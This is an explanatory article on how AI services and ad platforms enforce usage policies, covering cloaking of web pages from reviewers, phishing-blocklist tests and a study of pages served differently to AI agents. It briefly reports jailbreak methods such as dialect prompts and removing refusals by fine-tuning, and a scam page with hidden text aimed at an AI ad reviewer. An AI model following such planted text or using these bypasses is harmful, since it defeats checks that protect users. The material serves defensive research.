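# Why the written usage policies of AI services differ from their enforcement

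## What it means for a usage policy to be enforced

A usage policy is a provider's published set of rules on what people may use its service for. Web hosts, social networks and advertising platforms had such policies long before AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These policies typically prohibit fraud, malware and sexual images of children, but some people break the rules anyway. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, which the company's rules already prohibited.

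Anyone can read a provider's usage policy in half an hour, but it is much harder to find out what the provider does when someone breaks it. A written prohibition is worth little unless the provider enforces it.

### The rules and the people they bind

Providers give a usage policy legal force by making it part of a contract. A person who uses Claude agrees to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which include the policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, with or without an account. That includes people who chat in the app, developers whose software connects to the model through the developer interface (API), customers who buy access from a cloud provider or reseller, and the end users of anything they build. Someone who types a question into a shop's help window may therefore have to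 follow Anthropic's rules without having heard of the company.

Clauses differ a good deal in how much they spell out. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits "academic dishonesty" without further explanation. Anthropic's clause on deceptive campaigns is much more detailed and prohibits, among other things, distributing content through websites or accounts that appear independent "to hide that it comes from a common source".

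AI companies write these rules themselves, and Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found that they did so without input from users or outside partners, largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. (An acceptable use policy is the same thing as a usage policy, and a foundation model is a large AI model that can be adapted to many tasks.) Individuals cannot negotiate the terms, but large customers sometimes can. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that adapt the restrictions to certain government customers, and OpenAI grants specific partners exceptions case by case. An outsider who sees a prohibited use therefore cannot always tell whether it is a violation.

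Klyman's survey covered the early usage policies of 30 developers, as of April 2024, and sorted their rules into 127 kinds of prohibited use. Anthropic's policy included 69 of these, compared with six in the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, 21 prohibited harm to children or child sexual abuse material, and only seven mentioned weapons. The short policies prohibited more than the specific uses they listed, because all 30 developers also had a catch-all ban on generating content that breaks the law.

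Newer surveys found the same unevenness. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had in place in November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence, endangering children and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had rules on developing weapons. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services from the same month and found that every provider made users solely responsible for what the model produced, although users have no control over how the model works. None of the six offered guidance on how to meet that responsibility.

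### Five steps, and how each one leaks

Enforcement takes five steps: wording the rule, detecting a violation, deciding under uncertainty, acting, and keeping the violator from coming back. Violators can escape enforcement at any of these steps.

Enforcement depends first on wording, because a rule must be clear enough to apply. Before its October revision, Anthropic's policy spread restrictions on fake accounts and covert influence across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation; they are now in one section. Rules can also be too broad. Klyman points to the licence for Llama 2, a model that Meta released for download, which prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery that risked bodily harm, but did not define heavy machinery. A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot might have broken the rule. A harder problem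 arises when a rule is clear but depends on a fact outside the conversation. Anthropic prohibits finding or exploiting weaknesses in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner", so identically worded requests can be legitimate security testing or a violation, depending on whether the user has that authorization.

Services rely mostly on software to detect violations. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services mentioned automated filtering in their terms but none described the method. Users can get around these safeguards. Klyman cites experiments in which prompts in uncommon dialects, or with appeals to authority, got models to give prohibited answers despite their safety filters. In other experiments, researchers removed a model's trained refusals by training it further through the developer's API. When a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that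 make up the trained model), people can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. Twelve of Klyman's 30 developers had released their main models this way. Klyman also found little evidence that cloud companies that distribute models had built the tools to enforce each developer's rules. Amazon's cloud service, for example, offered models from seven developers in 2024, under policies that differed substantially.

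Detection produces a suspicion, and a person or an automated system then has to decide whether to act on it. An automated classifier typically scores each item for how likely it is to break a rule, and the enforcer picks the threshold score above which it acts. A lower threshold means fewer false negatives (violations the enforcer misses) and more false positives (permitted items it acts on). Anthropic reserves the right to act where it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy. It also states that triggering one of its automatic blocks does not by itself indicate a violation, so the blocks must sometimes stop permitted requests.

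Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Security policy audits* (Narayanan and Lee, 2022) describes a test in which researchers phoned customer service at five American mobile carriers and tried to have their own numbers moved to a new SIM card, as a thief would. They succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts. Some of the carriers' identity checks were weak by design, but some employees forgot to check, gave the caller hints, or went ahead after the caller had failed. The calls took no technical skill, and neither do many policy violations, in which the violator uses the service just as everyone else does.

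Strict decisions can also do harm. Klyman argues that bans on drug-related content can restrict organisations that try to make drug use less dangerous, and cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. Researchers can lose their accounts for probing a model for weaknesses. An enforcer that acted on every suspicion would miss few violations but would also shut out many of the people its rules are meant to protect.

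A provider can act on a violation in several ways. Anthropic lists warning the user and throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating access. Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six services explained which violations lead to suspension and which to termination. When enforcement fails at this stage, it is usually because the action is too mild to change anything. A refused request, for example, delays the user by a few seconds and gives a hint about what to rephrase. A provider may also do nothing. Klyman reports that Google had disclosed taking no enforcement actions under its policy for generative AI, and suggests that some firms may publish rules as a kind of public relations, since an unenforced policy costs them nothing.

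A violator who loses an account can try to open another. Anthropic prohibits getting around a ban with a new or existing account, and prohibits others from giving a banned person access. Someone who ignored the original rule is unlikely to follow this one, so it works only as far as the company can recognise the same person behind a different account. Violators can also move to a provider with looser rules or to a downloaded model that requires no account. One company's figures can therefore improve while the total harm stays the same.

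### Why a count of removals is not enough

Providers that report on enforcement tend to publish counts, such as the number of items removed or accounts banned. Readers can conclude little from these counts, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a service carries 10,000 items, such as ads, images or conversations, and 200 of them break a rule. The prevalence of violations, their share of all items, is 2%. The enforcer removes 100 items, of which 60 are violations and 40 are not. Its enforcement rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of all violations it acts on, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. Its precision is the share of its actions that hit violations, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Of the 9,900 items that remain, 140 still break the rule, so prevalence has fallen only from 2% to about 1.4%.

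An enforcer that announced "we removed 100 items" would be telling the truth. It could make the same announcement in very different situations:

| Violations among 10,000 items | Violations among the 100 removals | Enforcement rate | Precision | Violations left among 9,900 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% | 140 |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 100% | 1,900 |

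The enforcer in the last row never makes a wrongful removal but leaves many violations in place. The one in the middle row catches every violation, but half of its removals are mistakes. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If removals double from one year to the next, the enforcer may have become better at detection or lowered its threshold, or there may be twice as many violations. The unit matters too, since one banned account may have sent a single forbidden request or ten thousand.

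Precision is easier to check than the enforcement rate, because the enforcer can recheck the 100 items it removed. The enforcement rate depends on the 140 violations the enforcer missed, and to estimate that number it has to examine a sample of the items it left alone.

Knowing the enforcement rate is not enough to tell which step is letting violations through. In the first row, the software might have flagged only 70 of the 200 violations, of which reviewers confirmed 60, or it might have flagged 180, of which cautious reviewers let 120 go. Better detection would help a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

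This caution may be justified, because when violations are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more permitted items than violations. If 200 of the same 10,000 items are violations, a detector that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted items will flag 180 violations and 490 permitted items, so only about 27% of its flags will be correct. A provider that banned users on such flags alone would mostly ban people who had done nothing wrong.

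Companies publish little about how they enforce their policies. Klyman cites a 2024 exercise in which 10 of 14 developers disclosed some high-level details of their enforcement, eight disclosed whether users can appeal, and seven disclosed whether users receive a justification. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of what AI companies disclose, counts the method of enforcement and statistics on enforcement as two of its 100 items. The average company scored about 40 across all 100, down from 58 the year before. The lack of numbers matters because, as Narayanan and Lee argue from their audits, showing that a flaw exists is not enough to make policymakers act. Without some measure of scale, a company can dismiss the examples as one-offs.

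### What advertising can and cannot teach

Online advertising has had this problem for longer. An advertising platform takes material from many customers who sign up on their own, and it has to judge most of it by machine. The customers it might ban also pay it. Most platforms have an ad review, a largely automated check before an ad appears or while it runs.

Developers who built on OpenAI's models once had to register their applications and, until October 2022, wait for approval. That November, according to its policy changelog, the company dropped registration and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. It still requires advance approval for a few uses, including law enforcement and, under its newest rules, services that give third parties direct access to its models.

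Advertising is a useful comparison mainly because outsiders can see ads. Meta keeps a public, searchable database of the ads on its platforms, the Ad Library. Researchers can collect ads, compare them with the rules and count the violations. Chatbot conversations are private, and nobody outside the company can sample them. Much of what researchers have measured about enforcement therefore comes from advertising.

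The two kinds of enforcer face different difficulties, though. An ad reviewer sees one view of someone else's web page. The owner can hide evidence of a violation by changing the page after the review, or by showing the reviewer a harmless version while ordinary visitors get the real one, a trick known as cloaking.

An AI provider that runs its own model receives every request and produces the answer itself, so it can refuse before anything forbidden exists, whereas an advertising platform can only decline to distribute what the advertiser has already made. But the AI provider doesn't know the user's purpose or what happens to the output. For example, a request for a polite message asking a bank's customers to confirm a recent payment may come from the bank or from someone planning to rob those customers, and the finished text can be identical. An ad reviewer who saw the same page as customers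 could often tell whether it was fraudulent, but an AI provider can read the whole conversation and still not know who is asking or why.

The provider knows even less about users who reach its model through a developer's product, because it receives only what the product passes on, which may not include anything about who is asking. Closer monitoring would supply some of this information, but Klyman warns that it could also lead to breaches of privacy where data protection is weak. For some sensitive work, Anthropic has tried verification programs, which users in security research and the life sciences can apply to join. Those who qualify get access with adjusted safeguards, and the company gets some evidence of their purpose that the requests themselves could not provide.

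## Web pages that show reviewers one thing and users another

Each time someone opens a web address, a server generates a page that can vary with the visitor. Most of these differences are harmless. A newspaper may send phones a narrower layout, and a shop may list prices in the visitor's currency. Cloaking is the deceptive use of this technique, in which a reviewer gets an innocent page and a customer gets, say, a shop selling counterfeit handbags.

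Advertising platforms are vulnerable to this trick because they rely heavily on crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. If the crawler receives the harmless page, the ad will pass, no matter how clear the rule is or how careful the reviewer is. Outside researchers who try to count violations have the same problem, since their crawlers may also receive the harmless pages.

### How a server recognises a reviewer

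People who want to cloak a page can buy software for it. In *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published a broad study of this software and its effect on Google's search results and ads. They searched underground forums for cloaking packages, ranked the packages by how often people discussed them, and obtained the ten most popular, which cost between $167 and $13,188. They then took the programs apart to see how the software distinguished reviewers from customers.

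The programs used three classes of signal, one of which was network signals, which concern where a request comes from. Organisations hold internet addresses in blocks, so a request from a search engine's block identifies its sender. Sellers offered lists of such addresses. One cost $350 a year, was updated twice a day and held about 54,000 addresses, mostly search engines'. Another covered more than 50 million addresses at 122 organisations, including 30 security companies and a few universities.

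Browser signals describe the program that makes the request. Every browser or crawler sends a short text identifying itself, called the User-Agent. Google's crawler, for example, includes the name Googlebot. A server can also test whether the program behaves like a full browser, for instance by checking that it runs the scripts on the page. Context signals describe how the visitor arrived and what happens next. A customer typically comes from a search page or an ad and then clicks on something, whereas a simple crawler works through a list of addresses.

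Invernizzi and colleagues compared the six most sophisticated packages in detail. All six checked the visitor's IP address, the name the visitor's software declared and the page the visitor came from. Each also made at least one other check, but none of these was common to all six. None of the packages used the subtler methods of recognising browsers that academics had already published. The researchers thought the sellers did not need them because the simple checks still worked. They also warned that they did not know how many people used the ten packages in the study.

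### A detector that visits each page as eleven different people

A server that cloaks treats some visitors differently from others, so one way to catch it is to visit as several kinds of visitor and compare the results. Invernizzi and colleagues set up 11 browsing profiles. Three identified themselves as Googlebot and connected from Google's network, six connected from a commercial data centre with various browsers and settings, one used a home connection, and one used a mobile network. Each profile visited every page three times, for a total of 33 visits per page.

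Honest pages also differ between visits, because news sites change their headlines and ads rotate. The repeat visits showed how much a page normally varies, since the same profile received three copies of it. The detector then compared the text, layout, images, screenshots, topics and network traffic of the copies that different profiles received, and measured those differences against the page's normal variation. A news site therefore needed a much larger difference between profiles than a static page before it looked suspicious.

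The researchers trained and tested the detector on 94,946 labelled addresses. About 75,000 belonged to popular websites, which they assumed did not cloak, and about 20,000 to counterfeit luxury shops that an earlier study had caught cloaking against Google. The detector classified 95.5% of the addresses correctly and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the non-cloaking ones.

The detector's 95.5% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 79% of the sites were honest and a program that declared every page honest would have scored 79%. The detector also missed 18% of the counterfeit shops. Some of its errors came from incorrect labels, because some shops had gone offline or did not cloak, and a few popular sites carried ads that cloaked. The true rates of missed cloaking and false alarms were therefore probably somewhat lower.

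Reviewers with less money than Google may have to use fewer profiles. When the researchers cut the system down to three (a desktop browser, a mobile browser and Googlebot), false positives stayed fairly low, but the detector missed about twice as many cloaked pages.

### Why 4.9% is not the share of all ads that cloak

The researchers then ran the detector on 135,577 unlabeled addresses from Google's search results and ads. It found cloaking in 4.9% of the ads, about 1,000 of 20,506, and in 11.7% of the top 100 search results. The researchers attributed the lower rate in ads to the cost of advertising. The cloaked content included dubious apps that filled phones with advertising, fake virus scanners and some outright malware.

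These percentages describe searches and ads that the researchers picked because cheating was common there. The search results came from queries for luxury brands, and the ads targeted mobile users and were tied to weight-loss products or popular apps. This choice greatly affects the results. Invernizzi and colleagues cite earlier work that found cloaking in 2.2% of searches for trending terms but in 61% of the results for one very specific query about buying a prescription drug. The study did not look at ads for products such as garden furniture, whose sellers have much less reason to cloak than sellers of miracle diets.

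The percentages also don't measure how good Google's ad review was, because the sample contained only ads that had survived Google's defences up to that point. If Google had already rejected 9,000 cloaked ads on these keywords, then 1,000 survivors would mean an enforcement rate of 90%. If it had rejected only 100, the rate would be about 9%. Invernizzi and colleagues explicitly did not claim that Google had failed to detect the ads they found, since they did not track whether it removed them later. The detector's errors also distort the 4.9%, although one can correct for them when the error rates are known.

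The comparison between ads and search results is more reliable, because the same detector examined both. Of the cloaked ads, 49.6% depended on whether the visitor's browser ran scripts, compared with 22.4% of the cloaked search results. Cloaked ads also tended to change the page in place (60.6%, compared with 22.0% for search) and seldom redirected the visitor. Many earlier detectors looked for suspicious redirects and would have missed most of these ads. A crawler that downloaded pages without running their scripts would also have done badly.

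### Planting fake phishing pages to test the crawlers

Many later measurements concern phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another company to collect passwords and card numbers. The enforcer is usually a web browser's built-in blocklist, which warns users away from known phishing pages. The blocklist's crawlers, like an ad reviewer's, can be shown a different page from the one users see. Phishing is also convenient to study because researchers can build harmless imitations and report them. This is a planted test, in which the auditor creates a violating item and submits it to see whether the enforcer catches it.

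Oest, Safaei and colleagues, in *PhishFarm* (2019), put 2,380 imitation PayPal pages online with PayPal's permission. Each page had a new domain name and one of six visitor filters modelled on real phishing pages; one of the six let everybody in and served as the control. The team reported the pages to anti-phishing organisations, ten in all, and recorded whether and when web browsers began to block them. Doupé, in *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk by one of the researchers, gives the results of the main experiment, which used 1,980 pages:

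| | Pages without cloaking | Pages with cloaking |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers loaded the page successfully | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| At least one browser blocked it | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Mean time until the block | 126 minutes | 238 minutes |

Cloaking halved a page's chance of being blocklisted and nearly doubled the time blocklisting took. The results for uncloaked pages, in the left-hand column, are almost as worrying. Every one of those pages was reported and crawlers loaded nearly all of them, yet no browser blocked half of them, a failure that better crawlers could not have fixed.

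Browsers were also less likely to block cloaked pages than uncloaked ones after a crawler had loaded them. They blocked about 37% as many cloaked pages as crawlers had loaded, compared with 51% for uncloaked pages. One possible reason is that a first crawler got through but a later one, whose visit would have decided whether the page was blocked, did not. After the researchers disclosed their results, the anti-phishing organisations got better at handling several of the filters. They also made blocking more consistent on phones, where popular browsers had not been applying the blocklists as intended.

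Some cloaking runs as a script in the visitor's browser, where anyone who visits the page can examine it, unlike filtering code that stays on the server. Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021), in *CrawlPhish*, built a program that forced these scripts down every possible branch and compared screenshots of the results. If one branch led to an innocent page and another to a fake login form, the page was cloaking. They ran the program on 112,005 phishing sites live in 2018 and 2019 and found this kind of cloaking in 31.3%. The share rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019.

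These figures are probably too low for cloaking as a whole, because the program did not count filtering on the server. The sites also came from a database of reported phishing, which left out any site that hid well enough to go unreported.

The kind of check that cloaking sites used also changed. The share that waited for the visitor to do something before showing the fake page rose from 40% in 2018 to 61% in 2019. The researchers thought this was because imitating human behaviour is harder for crawlers than getting past other checks.

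Zhang and colleagues also tested 150 planted pages that used three of these interactive checks. After seven days, Chrome and Opera had blocked none of the pages and Microsoft Edge had blocked 21. Edge's blocks were partly luck, because Microsoft's system mistook the scrambled code for malware without detecting the fake login form. All 150 pages were cloaked, so the test does not show how many the browsers would have blocked without cloaking, though the control group in *PhishFarm* suggests about half.

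A violator who filters visitors also risks turning away victims. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues hired 1,000 people online and asked what they saw on three harmless pages with the same checks. Of the 879 who gave usable answers, all got past one check and 98% got past another, but only 43% got past the third. A phisher could therefore use either of the first two checks and lose almost no victims.

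### Most cloaking is copied

Many phishers build their pages from a kit, a ready-made package that often includes cloaking. Estimates of how often vary widely. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites an analysis that found cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 kits. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023, 46.1% blocked visitors from listed addresses and 21.8% made no attempt at evasion. The two collections came from different sources, and a kit may include a filter that its user never switches on, so neither study gives a good estimate of how many live phishing pages use cloaking.

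Both kinds of evidence show that the code is repetitive. Ousat and colleagues found the same address list, nearly unchanged, in 126 kits, and saw little change in the methods over the years. In the *CrawlPhish* data, a fifth of the code families accounted for about three quarters of the cloaked sites. This fits the Google team's 2016 finding that the packages they bought relied on much the same signals. This repetition helps enforcers, because they can recognise copied code wherever it turns up.

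Enforcers can also vary the network, device and declared identity they use to visit a page. Nakano and colleagues built a system that makes a quick first visit, looks up similar pages from the past and asks a language model what sort of visitor the page is probably meant for. It then visits again, posing as that visitor. Over 21 days and 32,487 suspicious addresses, this raised phishing detection by up to 33.8% compared with a standard crawler in an American data centre. The system used 91 visitor profiles, so the 11 that Google's researchers had used would probably no longer be enough.

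Crawlers and people can receive different pages even when nobody intends to deceive. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a comparison of web crawlers with human browsing, cites a study in which a crawler revisited the pages that 30 participants had browsed. The crawler did not find fingerprinting, a way of recognising visitors by the traits of their devices, on 45% of the websites where the participants had encountered it. Researchers who find such a difference therefore still have to show that someone intended it.

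### Cloaking services in 2026

Advertisers no longer need to understand how cloaking works to use it. *1Campaign* (2026), a report by the security company Varonis, describes a service built to get malicious ads past Google's review. Its developer had run the service for more than three years and offered customer support through Telegram. The control panel scores each visitor for signs of being a scanner, and customers can restrict the real page to particular countries and devices. The service also includes a tool for launching the ads.

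The signals are the same as in 2016, namely the visitor's network, browser and behaviour. The service adds convenience and, apparently, a great deal of caution. Screenshots of one campaign showed that the service had let through only 10 of 1,676 visitors. Varonis takes such numbers as evidence of how effectively the service excludes security companies, but they may equally show how many ordinary people it turned away, since nobody knows who the other 1,666 visitors were.

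A cloaker, like an enforcer, has to choose how strictly to filter. A strict filter keeps out reviewers but also turns away customers whose clicks an advertiser may have paid for. Invernizzi and colleagues expected that as cloakers added more checks, they would become harder to detect but would reach fewer people. An enforcer can therefore reduce cloakers' reach without catching any more ads, if its crawlers resemble customers so closely that cloakers have to turn real customers away.

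The evidence on 1Campaign is thin. It comes from screenshots and the developer's advertising. Varonis sells a competing detection product, and its report gives no count of the ads that got past Google. Still, 1Campaign's three years in business suggest that customers thought the service worked.

Platforms that use language models to review ads have a further problem, because a page can include hidden text aimed at the model. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, first reported a scam page with hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. When Unit 42 described the case again in 2026, it knew of no confirmed success against a reviewer in actual use.

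### How PARALLAX compares what an AI agent and a person receive

AI agents now open web pages for their users, read them and report back, which creates a new opportunity for cloaking. The victim of a cloaked ad at least sees the real page, but someone who relies on an agent sees only the agent's answer and can't know that the agent received different content from what a person would see. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) presents PARALLAX, a system for measuring how often this happens. The system is also a good model for any audit that has to distinguish deliberate differences in treatment from accidental ones.

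PARALLAX changes one thing at a time, which in the main experiment was the name given in the User-Agent text, where most agents identify themselves. ChatGPT's page fetcher, for example, calls itself ChatGPT-User. The requests were otherwise identical, so if the replies differed by more than the page's usual variation, the name was the reason.

PARALLAX measures that usual variation by visiting the page as a browser both before and after the agent's visit. It first opens the page under the name of the Chrome browser, then under 15 other names in random order, and finally as Chrome again. It makes a third Chrome visit at a random point in between. The 18 visits to a page take one to two minutes.

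The system then scores how much any two copies differ. It cuts the main text of each copy into overlapping runs of five words and works out what share of all the distinct runs occurs in both copies. The difference, *d*, is 1 minus that share, so identical texts score 0 and texts with nothing in common score 1. From this it calculates how far the agent's copy departs from what a browser gets:

displacement = min( *d*(first browser copy, agent copy), *d*(last browser copy, agent copy) ) − *d*(first browser copy, last browser copy)

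On a hypothetical news page, headlines might change so quickly that the two browser copies differ by 0.20. If the agent's copy differs from them by 0.22 and 0.21, the displacement is 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01, which is not evidence that the site sent the agent different content. If it differs by 0.70 and 0.65, the displacement is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, and the site almost certainly did. PARALLAX uses the smaller difference because a page may change during the minute, and the agent's copy should resemble whichever browser copy is closer in time.

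A sentence slipped into a long article would hardly change this score, so PARALLAX also counts the words in sentences that appear in the agent's copy but in neither browser copy, including text invisible on the screen. It then subtracts from this count the number of words that typically appear in one browser copy but not the other.

PARALLAX uses the third Chrome visit to decide how large a score must be to count. It treats this visit as if it came from an agent, but the visitor is really a browser, so anything the system flags is a false alarm. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds so that false alarms would occur on at most 1% of sites. The same limit applies to an agent's visit if the site treats agents like browsers, because that visit is then equivalent to one more browser visit at a random moment. They chose the thresholds on half of the sites and tested them on the other half, where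 the false alarm rate was 0.9%.

When the researchers flagged any difference in text from the first browser copy, they flagged 7.2% of sites for the extra Chrome visit, which was the control, and 7.7% to 8.9% for the AI names. Without that control, an auditor could have reported that one site in twelve deceives AI agents, when nearly all of those differences were ordinary changes to the page.

Chen and colleagues also tested PARALLAX on pages they had built to show AI agents something different. It caught 97% of the changes and raised no false alarms, though it found only 42% of very small cuts, its weakest result. It found all of the planted messages to AI systems, but this probably overstates its ability, because the researchers wrote those messages with the same kinds of phrases that the detector searches for. On the real web, the researchers found three of the four sites with such messages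 only by reading through the flagged text themselves.

### Refusals were common and secret pages rare

The main survey started from the 10,000 most popular web domains in October 2026. Many of these host no ordinary web page, refuse all automated visits or duplicate another site, so the results cover 4,705 distinct sites. Of these, 74% sent a visitor identifying itself as ChatGPT-User the same page they sent a browser, 5% sent an altered page and 21% refused. Refusals included error messages, security challenges and requests that went unanswered for 25 seconds.

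The other names show what the sites were reacting to:

| Declared name | Sites that refused | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the control visit) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI | 26.2% | 4.3% |

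Sites turned away a false Googlebot about as often as a false ChatGPT-User, so most of them were not singling out AI. They seem to have been refusing visitors that claimed a well-known name but could not prove it. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from addresses that the company publishes, to open 180 pages that had refused their false Claude-User. The fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages and declined another 14% because of the sites' stated wishes. Sites blocked only 2%. The researchers did not run this test with OpenAI's fetcher, so the 21% may be a poor estimate of how often sites refuse the real ChatGPT.

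The refusals also had little to do with the sites' written rules. A website can list the automated visitors it does not want in a public file called robots.txt. But 88% of the refusals of AI fetchers came from sites whose file did not exclude them, and 62% of the sites that did exclude a fetcher served it anyway. Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that deliver web pages on behalf of other sites, delivered pages for 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. In this case, the written policy and its enforcement were largely the work of different people.

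Sites usually altered pages for innocent reasons. Most sites that changed the page for an AI name also changed it for the unknown bot, often to a simpler version. The researchers found only four sites that sent AI agents text addressed to AI systems and left it out of the browser's copy. Two of these offered documentation for coding agents, and one introduced its documentation to AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page it sent to AI agents but not in the page it sent to human readers and Googlebot.

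Four is a minimum, however, because PARALLAX reads only text and would miss a changed image. More importantly, a site's owner could deceive ChatGPT by showing the false page only to visitors from OpenAI's own IP addresses, which the researchers could not connect from.

### What an auditor gives away by giving a name

These results matter to outside auditors because a service may treat an auditor who announces the audit differently from everyone else. A refusal is the easier case because the auditor notices it, but dropping the pages that refused can still bias the results by making the web look more open than it is. Chen and colleagues had this problem when they repeated their survey some days later. By then, 816 sites no longer gave usable results, and 48% of those had refused AI names the first time.

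An auditor who checks a cloaked ad receives a harmless page, records that the ad follows the rules and never discovers the mistake. Estimates of how common violations are will therefore be too low. The same could happen to someone who tests a chatbot from an account that the provider knows belongs to a researcher.

Auditors can avoid being shown a different page by looking like ordinary users. Chen and colleagues did not identify their study in their requests, because doing so would have changed how sites responded. To compensate, they sent each server at most one request every two seconds, solved no security challenges and never logged in. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested going further and letting users' own browsers report what they receive, so a cloaker would have no separate reviewer to recognise.

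Visiting a page as an ordinary user shows what users see, but not what the platform's reviewer saw. Outsiders can identify themselves as Googlebot but can't use its IP addresses, and only the researchers working with Google could view pages from inside its network. Someone who finds a scam behind a running ad therefore can't tell whether the platform's crawler received a clean page or the platform allowed the ad even though its crawler received the scam.

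## Outside audits of advertising rules at Facebook, Google and Twitter

Cloaking hides a violation behind a link, but many ads, such as a candidate's ad without the required label or an ad that consists of sexual words, break the rules openly. A platform's reviewers see the same ad as everyone else in these cases, so cloaking isn't the reason when such ads keep running.

Three teams of researchers have audited how Facebook, Google and Twitter enforce their advertising rules. One copied Facebook's ads every day to record them before the company took any down. Another submitted harmless ads to see whether Facebook and Google would reject them, and the third looked for ads in a random sample of tweets. Their percentages are not directly comparable because each team divided by a different total.

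### Recording Facebook's ads every day

Facebook relies on advertisers to label their own political ads. Before advertising about elections, politics or social issues, they must confirm their identity and location. They must then declare each ad as political and state who paid for it. In 2021 this was compulsory in about 120 countries, though the rule did not cover social issues in half of them. Facebook may stop an undeclared political ad during review, before it runs, or take it down later.

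Outsiders normally see too little to judge how well this works. The Ad Library keeps political ads for seven years, but at the time of the audit it removed other ads as soon as they stopped running, including any political ads that Facebook had failed to recognise.

For *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) copied ads from Facebook's ad library while they were still running. From July 2020 to February 2021, they followed advertisers that had recently run at least one political ad, recorded all their active ads about once a day, and checked each ad again 14 days after first seeing it. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers. About 4.2 million of the ads were political, meaning that the advertiser had declared them as such or Facebook had detected them. From the copies, the researchers could see which undeclared ads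 Facebook later took down and which it left up.

### Counting wrong detections and missed ads

Facebook detected 72,678 undeclared ads as political within 14 days. To check its accuracy, three of the researchers applied Facebook's own definition to a random sample of 300 such ads from American advertisers. They judged 65 to be political and 166 (55.3%) not to be, and could not agree on the other 69. If the same share of all 72,678 detections worldwide was wrong, Facebook made 40,191 wrong detections. The researchers counted the other 32,487 as correct.

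The researchers could not read the millions of remaining ads to find the political ones that Facebook had missed, so they used a part of the rule that needs little interpretation. Under it, any ad by a candidate, party or other political figure counts as political, whatever it says. They identified these advertisers from official registers, curated lists and the categories advertisers chose for their own pages, and found that they had run 116,963 ads that they had not declared as political and Facebook had not detected.

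| | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook detected the ad | 32,487 | 40,191 |
| Facebook did not detect the ad | 116,963 | not counted |

Of the 72,678 undeclared ads that Facebook treated as political, 32,487 (45%) were political. Facebook missed another 116,963 undeclared political ads, so it acted on about 22% of the total.

The researchers' own *Summary of findings*, published by Cybersecurity for Democracy, gives the more dramatic figure of 83% for the share of ads on which Facebook made the wrong decision. This is the number of wrong detections and missed ads combined, divided by the 189,641 ads in the table. It excludes the tens of millions of non-political ads that Facebook correctly left alone, so it does not mean that Facebook gets most of its decisions about ads wrong.

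Many of Facebook's wrong detections are hard to explain. Of the 166 in the sample, 73 were ads for ordinary products or services. Protocol's *How political advertisers get away with skirting Facebook’s rules* (2021) mentions a recipe for peanut butter pie and a listing for a Ford pickup truck. Another 24 concerned COVID-19. Edelson said in Michigan Public's *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads* (2021) that Facebook had flagged ads for showing a person in a mask. It then exempted government health bodies from the rule, apparently because it could not tell political ads about the pandemic from notices about where to get a vaccine, but a community group advertising a vaccination drive could still lose its ad.

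### How much the 22% depends on its assumptions

The enforcement rate changes a good deal if one changes the assumptions behind it. The table below recalculates it from the researchers' counts.

| Assumption | Political ads Facebook acted on | All undeclared political ads | Enforcement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 32,487 | 149,450 | 22% |
| Every detection was correct | 72,678 | 189,641 | 38% |
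| Detections the researchers disagreed on were wrong | 15,747 | 132,710 | 12% |
| Clearly political advertisers only | 6,010 | 122,973 | 5% |
| Ad review also correctly stopped 300,000 ads (an invented number) | 332,487 | 449,450 | 74% |

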